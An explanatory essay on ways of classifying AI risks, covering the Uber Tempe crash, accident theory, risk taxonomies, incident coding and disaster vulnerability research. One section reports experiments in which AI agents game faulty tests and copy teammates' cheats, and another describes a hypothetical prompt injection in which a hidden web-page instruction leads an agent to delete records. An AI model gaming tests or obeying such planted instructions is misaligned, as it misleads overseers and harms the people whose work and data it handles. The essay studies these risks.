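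Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can bind every competitor at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle to doing so is that regulators lack resources and competence. No authority can bind all countries in this way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Each side could understand that the weapons are prone to accidents and still deploy them. Governments have sometimes solved such problems by agreement, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

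### How AI changes its surroundings

AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI affects its surroundings by changing the situation in which people make decisions. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each country keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest that AI could create monopolies by favouring large companies, or make personal data so profitable that privacy erodes.

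A database of AI incidents would probably miss all of these harms, because they can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. It is also hard to prove that AI caused them. Someone who blames AI for a war fought without it has to show that AI caused the fear, and that older quarrels would not have led to the war anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves said it remained to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

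### A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona

Competition and incentives affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the Uber crash of 18 March 2018. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched several times before settling on a bicycle. With each switch it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for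 people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By then, avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and the designers had ruled out emergency braking just to soften an impact. The system instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

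The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Her distraction came near the end of what the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called "a long chain of actions and decisions" leading to the collision, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). In autumn 2017 Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, who then had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, this doubled the miles that two employees could log. Cameras filmed the operators,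 but managers seldom watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. The self-driving unit had no safety division, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

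### What the incentives explain

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and saw internal documents. The employees described managers who feared that the company's new chief executive would cancel the project and who wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. One document limited a year-end public demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days after it circulated, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Some employees could also earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

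Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a similar account in February 2019, writing that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. But the NTSB's report, published nine months later, found that the car had detected something early but did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the commentators who first blamed the technology were partly right.

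The people involved also gave safety and engineering reasons for their choices. The engineers' email argued that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. These reasons may have been sincere, but after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system took priority. Since the engineers could solve these problems once they had to, incentives had probably affected how hard they tried before.

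Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test gives one answer for this death and another for the risk of such deaths. If this operator had watched the road, Herzberg would probably have lived. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and had already caught others using their phones, so replacing one of them would have barely changed the chance that some Uber car would kill somebody. Uber itself could have cut that risk sharply by keeping the second person in the car, whatever its competitors did, so calling the crash structural does not excuse the company.

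### A fourth category or a way of looking at the others

Google DeepMind's plan lists structural risks as a fourth category beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective that analysts can apply to any risk. The Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes. When researchers publish a language model to get into journals and build their reputations, and a propagandist then uses it to spread lies, the misuse has structural causes.

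If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. They would ask instead how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much that risk would fall if someone changed the incentives. They accept that one could define a category of risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundary would be vague.

One reader still thought the post overemphasised accident and misuse, and doubted that Uber's engineers could have been unaware that they were making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed. In a later comment, he wrote that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. One could call an event an accident if it was mostly incompetence, misuse if it was mostly malice and structural if it was mostly incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what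 "mostly" would mean.

The structural perspective seems more useful than the structural category for events like the Uber crash, where choosing one label would hide part of the explanation. The category is still useful for cases such as the nuclear one, which would otherwise have no heading. A planner can reasonably set the category aside, as Shah and colleagues did for their technical paper, if it contains only risks that don't fit the other categories. But if the planner also sets aside bonuses, deadlines and competition, they lose the explanation of many accidents.

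### Disasters in which no part fails

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems, such as nuclear power stations, are so complex that operators cannot foresee how their parts will interact, and so tightly connected that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system is arranged, however rare they are. They can happen even if every part works as designed. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's track and delayed braking by design, and either choice would have mattered less if a second person had been watching the road.

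*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies things.) The paper draws six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, always rush, suppress bad news, mistake safe parts for a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. At Chernobyl, for example, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet production quotas. This left a late shift running the reactor in a dangerous state that it did not recognise.

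Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew about the risks before disasters like these, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They reject the explanation that the disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. This is hard to reconcile with Perrow's account of unforeseen interactions, on which they also rely, because nobody can act on a danger that nobody foresaw. Probably both kinds of disaster occur, and they need different remedies. If engineers cannot predict how a system's parts will interact, they can make the system simpler. If somebody already knows about the danger, that person needs the power to stop the work. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but they could not prevent the launch. Kroll and colleagues add that appointing an official critic achieves little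 if the critic has no influence over decisions.

Uber's failure mostly involved a known hazard. The company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them, but Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had earlier blamed a human driver when its cars ran red lights in San Francisco, though the automated system turned out to be at fault.

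*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that operator error is a product of the operator's working environment. Leveson also distrusts causal chains, however long, because investigators who trace them tend to stop at a broken part or a careless person. She proposes instead listing the conditions that must always hold and deciding who will enforce them. For Uber, one such condition would be that a test car drives itself only when somebody is watching the road. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

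The evidence from disasters is limited because investigators study organisations after something has gone wrong. Many companies rush their work and ignore bad news without causing a disaster, and nobody investigates them. Case studies can therefore show how these habits led to a disaster, but not how much each one raises the risk.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them using the same OpenAI model. Each experiment changed one feature of the agents' surroundings and left the rest alone. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete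 the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check marked code in the file as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then planted cheats in the file and varied the accompanying text. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it.

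Rejecting cheats was not enough to prevent more cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid assigned only the planted cheater at random, so the experiments with planted files are better evidence of causation. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they posted none.

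Removing one cheater would have made little difference in the teams, because a third of their agents cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison, the sentence corresponds to the steepness of the slope. The planted cheater probably mattered more in the networks, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of the same size with an empty file and no planted cheater.

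These results weaken the idea that misalignment is a property of the model alone. An evaluator who tested OpenAI's model in isolation would have recorded a 7% cheating rate and could have badly misjudged how it would behave in a team. But the model also matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The task matters too, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would change the agents' surroundings without retraining them.

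### Who is harmed, and why

Bonuses and missing safeguards explain why Uber's car was dangerous, but not why it killed Elaine Herzberg in particular. Writers on the structural causes of the crash have paid her little attention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call her only "the victim", Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly describe her as a passenger, and Kroll and colleagues call her a bicyclist. These errors don't affect their arguments about incentives, which would be the same whoever had been in the road.

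The NTSB also recorded that the pedestrian had no home address. The median contained brickwork that looked like a path, alongside signs telling people to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment, and the NTSB listed her crossing among the factors that contributed to the crash. These details help explain how she came to be exposed, but not the root causes of her vulnerability, such as why she had no home. They also show that Uber's design most endangered people who cross away from crosswalks.

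Natalie Jones makes a broader version of this complaint in "Beyond 'Error and Terror'", a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues. "Error" and "terror" are the astronomer Martin Rees's terms for catastrophes that individuals or small groups cause by mistake or on purpose. The terms roughly match accident and misuse. Jones welcomes the later work on institutions and systems, but also wants researchers to ask who suffers most from a risk, and who gains or loses from the measures against it.

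Her main example is climate change. Researchers on global catastrophes often describe it as the sum of small choices by everyone. That is a structural explanation, since no single person's choice makes much difference. Jones objects that it hides who did what. The richest 10% of people produced 52% of cumulative carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, while the poorest half produced 7% and are generally more vulnerable to the effects. Remedies can also harm people. Dams built for clean electricity have displaced people who were already marginalised, and turning crops into fuel has raised food prices for the poor. Jones thinks that decades of deadlock in climate negotiations began when rich countries treated fairness as an unnecessary obstacle. She still sees a place for work on error and terror, and largely leaves who bears the risks of AI to future research.

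An example from Kroll and colleagues suggests what that research might look for. A US healthcare model used patients' past medical costs to measure how ill they were and select them for extra care. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that this measure would introduce it. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers' choice of measure explains why the model was wrong, but its errors fell on Black patients because of an inequality that predated it.

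## Recording several properties instead of one label

For a case like the engineer's secretly loyal model, an analyst can fill in several fields, such as who acted, when, and what they intended. This keeps information that a single label would lose, and lets readers sort the records however they need to.

### Who caused it, on purpose or not, and when

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, took this approach to 1,725 risks, which they extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Slattery and colleagues could not fit causes and harms into one scheme, so they built two. Their domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas, such as misinformation and privacy, with 24 subdomains. Their causal taxonomy, which they adapted from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, records three properties:

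- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each property also has the value "other", for risks that fit both main values or that the source describes too vaguely. In the version of March 2026, 1,480 risks had enough detail for the causal taxonomy, and they divide as follows:

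| Property | Main values | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

Three in ten of these risks therefore fit neither "intentional" nor "unintentional". For some, the source didn't specify intent, as with a warning that external tools "present trustworthiness and privacy issues". Others could happen either way, such as an AI system infringing people's privacy through the data it collects. A better description would let us classify the first kind but not the second, so 30% is only an upper limit on the share of risks that can't be classified by intent.

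"Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary speech, because it covers any expected outcome. The paint manufacturer who expected the fish to die therefore counts as acting intentionally, even without wanting them to die. It is unclear whether Bob acted intentionally, because he only suspected a takeover.

The causal taxonomy has no separate value for misalignment. The domain taxonomy includes it as a subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. It also includes "competitive dynamics" as a subdomain, although a race between companies is a cause of harm more than a kind of harm. One of the seven domains is called "Malicious actors & misuse". Slattery and colleagues have kept much of the three-way division, but an analyst needs both taxonomies to recover it.

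The percentages describe what people write about, not what is likely to happen. A risk that twenty frameworks mention can count twenty times, and the repository doesn't record likelihood or severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also applies the causal taxonomy to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of real cases. In an earlier snapshot on the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, 51% of incidents were intentional and only 2% arose before deployment. Fraud and manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. Part of the difference probably comes from reporting, because fraud is more likely to make the news than a flaw that engineers catch before release.

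### Five questions about the creators

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort risks by accountability. They start from harm to a whole society and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares in minutes.
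2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected", as when a company generates artificial hate speech to test a filter and the collection leaks.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected". In one of their stories, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions.
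4. Did they intend harm? If not, it was "willful indifference", as when a company ignores its employees' warnings about a profitable product.
5. Were they acting for a state? The answer separates "state weaponization" from "criminal weaponization".

Every case of societal harm falls into some category, because each question has only two answers. Critch and Russell borrowed the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. They also acknowledge that a complete taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. For example, sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every risk but teach us nothing about them.

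Their tree handles Krueger's complaint better than the pair "accident" and "misuse" does, since a company that foresaw the harm and went ahead has its own type. But it classifies both negligent and blameless companies as "worse than expected", because neither expected the harm.

The order of the questions also affects what gets recorded. If ten competing companies each know that their products are dangerous, but no single group is accountable, the analyst stops at the first question and never records what the companies knew. Another question in the tree is about the creators' intentions. In Critch and Russell's example of criminals who fit explosives to delivery drones, the drones' makers wanted to deliver parcels, so the case reaches "criminal weaponization" only if the criminals count as creators because they modified the drones.

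### Seven dimensions and a chain of events

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has more fields and links most of their values to safety measures. Its intent and entity fields are much like those in the MIT repository. Competency is whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do. Polarity is whether one agent causes the harm or several interact. Linearity separates simple causal chains from feedback loops and cascades, the category that covers structural causes. Reach is whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or extends to third parties. Order separates direct effects from later ones, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

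For intentional risks, Chin lists stronger security for models and checks on who a company's customers are. For unintentional risks, Chin lists accountability mechanisms and analysis of past failures. Non-linear risks call for methods that examine a whole system instead of its parts.

Chin codes six catastrophic risks this way and then draws a pathway for each, from hazard to event to consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing organisms. A malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and a pandemic follows. Planners can act early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. They can use the dimensions to find measures for a whole class of risks, and a pathway to see where they could intervene in a particular chain of events.

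### An agent that obeys a web page

Suppose a company's AI agent compares suppliers' prices online. A vandal has hidden an instruction in one supplier's page for any AI that reads it to delete whatever records it can reach. The agent obeys, and the company loses its customers' orders and refund claims. The three traditional labels could all apply: misuse because the vandal wanted the harm, accident because the company did not, and misalignment because the agent pursued an aim that neither its makers nor its users had given it.

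Security researchers call the trick prompt injection. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan use a similar example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), in which an agent sends private information to a stranger. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent understands information or makes decisions.

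| Scheme | How an analyst could code the deletion | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, intent and timing | Human, intentional, after deployment; or AI, unintentional, after deployment; or "other", "other", after deployment | Why the agent was able to delete records |
| Accountability tree | Outside its scope, unless the same trick hits much of society | The vandal and the company that used the agent |
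| Seven dimensions | Intent disputed; incompetent; human and AI combined; single agent; linear; reach disputed; first-order | Why the agent was able to delete records |
| Hazard pathway | An agent with power to delete reads a hostile page, deletes the records, and customers lose their claims | Blame, unless the analyst adds it |
| Agent incident factors | Weak filtering of inputs; a malicious page and access to a deletion tool; text mistaken for an order | What happened to the customers |

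An analyst who focuses on the vandal would put the case in the most common combination in the MIT repository, which accounts for 18% of risks. One who focuses on the agent would put it in the second most common, with 14%. Slattery and colleagues' rule is to code a risk as "other" when it fits several values, which would put the case in a third group, with 4%. Three careful analysts could therefore classify the same deletion in three ways, because splitting one label into three fields still leaves open whose intention counts.

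The domain taxonomy handles this case better because it has a subdomain for attacks on AI systems' security. The case fits there whichever person the analyst has in mind.

If the trick hit thousands of companies at once, Critch and Russell's questions would concern the agent's developer. A developer who knew that web pages could hijack its product and expected serious harm to society would be willfully indifferent, while one who had not expected that harm would have made something worse than expected. This distinction would help a regulator decide how to treat the developer, but it would not help the police find the vandal.

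Chin's measures also need care. If the analyst codes the deletion as intentional, the list includes checking customers' identities, but the vandal only published a web page and didn't need to be anyone's customer. The pathway is more practical because it draws attention to the agent's power to delete. The company could have withheld that power, or required an employee to approve each deletion, without knowing the vandal's motives.

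### Whether coders agree

Recording more properties is useful only if different people code them the same way, and there is little evidence that they do. A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT repository, with team discussion where it seemed necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether outsiders would apply the taxonomies consistently.

The best direct evidence comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker, which uses language models to classify incidents. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same 10 incidents. The study measured their agreement on ordered scales with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.56 for the risk levels of the EU's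 AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm, which by the usual rule of thumb are "moderate" and "fair" agreement.

The two reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. On entity, intent and timing, every model matched the agreed answers clearly more often than the reviewers had matched each other. The researchers call this the easiest task for the models. But the comparison favours the models, because the reviewers' own score was measured before they discussed their answers, while the models were scored against the answers agreed afterwards. The result is equally compatible with causes being easy to code and with the reviewers having often disagreed about them, which would make their score easy to beat.

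Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies in the study. But they had developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents used to test the models, and they plan to try them on others. With so few incidents, one changed answer moves some scores by 10 percentage points.

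Kinds of harm may be easier to code than causes. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), researchers sorted 300 harms from news stories into the seven MIT domains by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced their labels with an average score of 0.90 out of 1. This result doesn't show that a second team would have chosen the same labels.

Even with perfect definitions, people would still disagree about how to classify some incidents because facts are missing. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, reviewed more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) and concluded that uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. For example, a reporter who doesn't know about the hidden sentence may report only that an agent deleted the records. One taxonomy in the database sensibly has coders mark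 each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

Even a single author can code the same risk inconsistently. Chin codes the gradual loss of human control as "variable" on competency and order in one place, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin also acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

### The price of more fields

A minister can remember three labels more easily than a scheme with many combinations of values. The MIT causal taxonomy allows 27 combinations, and Chin's seven dimensions allow 192, not counting those that use the value "variable". More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each field 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records about half the time with three fields and about a fifth of the time with seven. This matters more to an official who needs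 the whole record to be right than to a researcher who searches one field at a time.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests going further by scoring how relevant each category is to an incident. The deletion might then score high for a security attack and somewhat lower for an unreliable system. Researchers would learn more from those scores than from one label, but a company could not easily tell from them whether it had to report the incident to a regulator.

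Legal duties need more sharply defined categories than incident records do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that several taxonomies can coexist in one database because they are used to answer different questions, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine what people must do. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" by its harm. It gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other cases. The deadline is the same whether a vandal, a bug or a misaligned system caused the harm.

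California's SB 53 relies more on causes. It covers loss of control of an advanced model if someone dies or is injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. Neither provision would cover the deleted orders. The EU definition might cover them if a regulator regarded the deletion as serious harm to property or a breach of the customers' fundamental rights.

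These laws suggest a workable compromise, in which a database has many fields but a legal duty depends on only one or two of them. Regulators can also wait for the difficult answers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD proposes more detailed questions from the start, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor and whether anyone misused it on purpose. The company in the example could not answer the last question until somebody found the hidden sentence.

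### Who was harmed, but seldom why

Most of the extra fields describe the people and machines that produced the harm. Even the word "vulnerability" in the MIT repository usually means a flaw in an AI system that an attacker can exploit. Some subdomains do describe who is harmed, such as the one on AI that works worse for some groups than for others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also asked experts in a separate survey who is vulnerable to each risk.

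Chin's "reach" seems closest to exposure because it concerns whom the harm affects. But Chin codes biological and chemical attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity. That doesn't fit a pandemic, since most of its victims would have had no part in the attack. Chin's pathways are closer to disaster planning. In the account of gradual loss of control, workers displaced by AI are harmed when they can no longer afford basic necessities, and one remedy is to make sure they can.

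Incident researchers have begun to record who was harmed. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the type of person or organisation affected from news reports, along with the kind and severity of harm. The OECD's form has boxes for groups such as children and businesses, and a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would also record whether the harm can be remedied. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates 13 types of harm on five levels of severity. It rates each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

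A list of victims still doesn't explain why they were easy to hurt. Suppose the same hidden sentence reaches two companies that use the same agent. One restores its records from the previous night's backup. The other has no backup, and its customers are elderly people with no other source of medical supplies nearby. The two incidents would get different severity ratings, but the same entity, intent and timing, and the same answers to all of Critch and Russell's questions. None of those fields records the missing backup or the lack of another supplier.

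## Why disaster researchers put vulnerability first

Since the 1970s, disaster researchers have tried to explain why an event that ruins one household barely affects the one next door. Before then, most Western researchers studied the event itself. *The dialectics of disaster* (Malm, 2023) recounts that they explained the damage from a flood or an earthquake by physical features such as the slope of a hillside or the distance to a fault. Those who did consider people often treated them as poor judges of nature who kept rebuilding towns on the ruins left by earlier floods and earthquakes.

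### The argument of 1976

In 1970 enormous disasters struck Peru, the Nigerian region of Biafra and what is now Bangladesh. These and later disasters led some researchers to study the poor and marginal groups who suffered most. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published a short paper in *Nature* called "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters".

According to Malm's reconstruction, the researchers started from records showing that disasters were becoming more frequent and deadlier. They knew of no geological or climatic change over the previous fifty years that could explain this, so they assumed that extreme events were as likely as before and concluded that people must have become more vulnerable. They blamed poverty, because a minority controlled most resources and living standards were falling for much of the population.

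The argument has a gap, because disasters can increase without any change in hazards or vulnerability. One possible cause is greater exposure. If twice as many families live on a flood plain, a flood will probably kill more people, even if each family is as well protected as before. Better communications also mean that the outside world hears of disasters it would once have missed. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, later accepted that better reporting and governments' hopes of attracting foreign aid might explain some of the increase, but thought it was too rapid for these explanations alone.

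The geographer Kenneth Hewitt broadened the criticism in *Interpretations of Calamity* (1983), a collection of essays challenging what it called the "dominant view" of natural hazards. Hewitt complained that researchers treated disasters as an "archipelago" of exceptional events, cut off from ordinary life. He argued that the conditions of ordinary life largely determine in advance who will suffer. Michael Watts gave the example of a drought in northern Nigeria, which he regarded as at most a catalyst. Rich households survived it by drawing on large herds of cattle and other assets, while poor households had nothing to draw on.

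### From a history of injustice to a collapsed house

In *At Risk* (2003), Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues set out the best-known version of this idea, the Pressure and Release model. They compare the people in a disaster to a nut in a nutcracker, with a hazard pressing from one side and vulnerability from the other. Analysts trace the vulnerability back in stages, from people's living conditions when the hazard struck to causes that may be centuries old. One of the book's examples is the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that struck Guatemala at three in the morning on 4 February 1976 and killed about 23,000 people.

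**Unsafe conditions** are the stage closest to the harm. In Guatemala City, poor people lived in flimsy houses on steep slopes. In the highlands, many Mayan families slept in houses with unreinforced adobe walls. *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health emergency* (Hammer, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) notes that unsafe conditions in the original model also include the local economy, social relations and the actions of public bodies.

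**Dynamic pressures** are the processes that turn older causes into unsafe conditions. They include rapid urbanisation, deforestation, and a lack of training, local investment or press freedom. Guatemala's capital had been growing quickly, and many newcomers who needed to live near work could afford homes only on the sides of ravines.

**Root causes**, the most remote stage, concern the distribution of power and resources and the political and economic systems that maintain it. Guatemala had a long history of political violence and injustice, and its Mayan majority had little land or influence. Two years after the earthquake, one writer described the whole country as a "permanent disaster".

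When the **hazard** struck, slum dwellers and Mayans in poor towns and villages died at the highest rates. Middle-class families had stronger houses on safer sites and recovered more easily. A journalist called the event a "class-quake". Many survivors became more vulnerable in the years that followed. During the civil war, soldiers herded hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements, while others fled to remote mountains or to camps in Mexico. Many ended up in dangerous places, where they could be even less prepared for the next hazard.

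The "release" in the model's name means reducing vulnerability, which people can do at any stage. A builder can reinforce a wall, a city can open safer land to newcomers, and a government can share out land and power more fairly.

The early stages of the chain are harder to prove than the later ones. An engineer can test whether an adobe wall will fall down, but a historian trying to show that centuries of injustice put a particular family behind that wall has to consider other explanations, such as adobe being cheap and familiar. The ground also didn't shake equally everywhere, so the difference in deaths between rich and poor areas may be partly due to their distance from the fault.

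Hammer and colleagues write vulnerability as the product of root causes, dynamic pressures and unsafe conditions. They caution that their similar formula for risk is mainly conceptual, and the stages are probably best treated as a list of places to look for causes and remedies. Taken literally, the product would mean that removing the root causes would immediately eliminate vulnerability, even where unsafe adobe walls were still standing.

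### Does vulnerability shape disasters or cause them?

The Guatemalan case could support a weak or a strong claim about vulnerability. The weak claim is that the same hazard hurts some people much more than others because they are more vulnerable. The strong claim is that vulnerability causes disasters and hazards only trigger them. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?*, for example, calls vulnerabilities "the fundamental cause of disasters". Many researchers who agree avoid the phrase "natural disaster".

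Radix's *Unnatural hazards* argues briefly for the strong thesis: a hazard sometimes leads to a disaster and sometimes doesn't, and vulnerability accounts for the difference. But the same reasoning can also make the hazard seem fundamental. The slums of Guatemala City were as vulnerable on 3 February 1976 as they were the next day, when the earthquake struck, so the earthquake accounts for the difference between the two days. Which cause seems fundamental depends on whether one compares two places on the same day or one place on two days.

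Wisner and colleagues use the formula risk = hazard × vulnerability, which they call a "pseudo-equation". It doesn't favour either cause, because the risk is zero if either the hazard or the vulnerability is zero.

Wisner and colleagues put their main emphasis on vulnerability partly to correct an imbalance. They argue that officials tend to prefer technical work on hazards because reducing vulnerability may require land reform or strict building rules, which powerful people oppose. But they also say it would be "plainly wrong" to ignore hazards, and they describe a disaster in which vulnerability explains very little. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Engineers later put pipes into the lake to let the gas out safely, so the main remedy acted on the hazard.

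Researchers can also test a version of the strong thesis. Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* says that social conditions influence the scale of a disaster far more than the force of the hazard does. If so, a weak hazard in a vulnerable place should often do more harm than a strong hazard in a well-protected one.

### Haiti and Chile, 2010

Two earthquakes in early 2010 seem to show that death tolls depend on more than an earthquake's strength. Haiti's earthquake on 12 January had a magnitude of 7.0, while Chile's on 27 February had a magnitude of 8.8 and released about 500 times as much energy. About 525 people died in Chile, some of them in the tsunami that followed. Haiti's government put its death toll at 316,000, while a report commissioned by the US aid agency estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. On these figures, Haiti lost roughly 90 to 600 times as many people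 as Chile.

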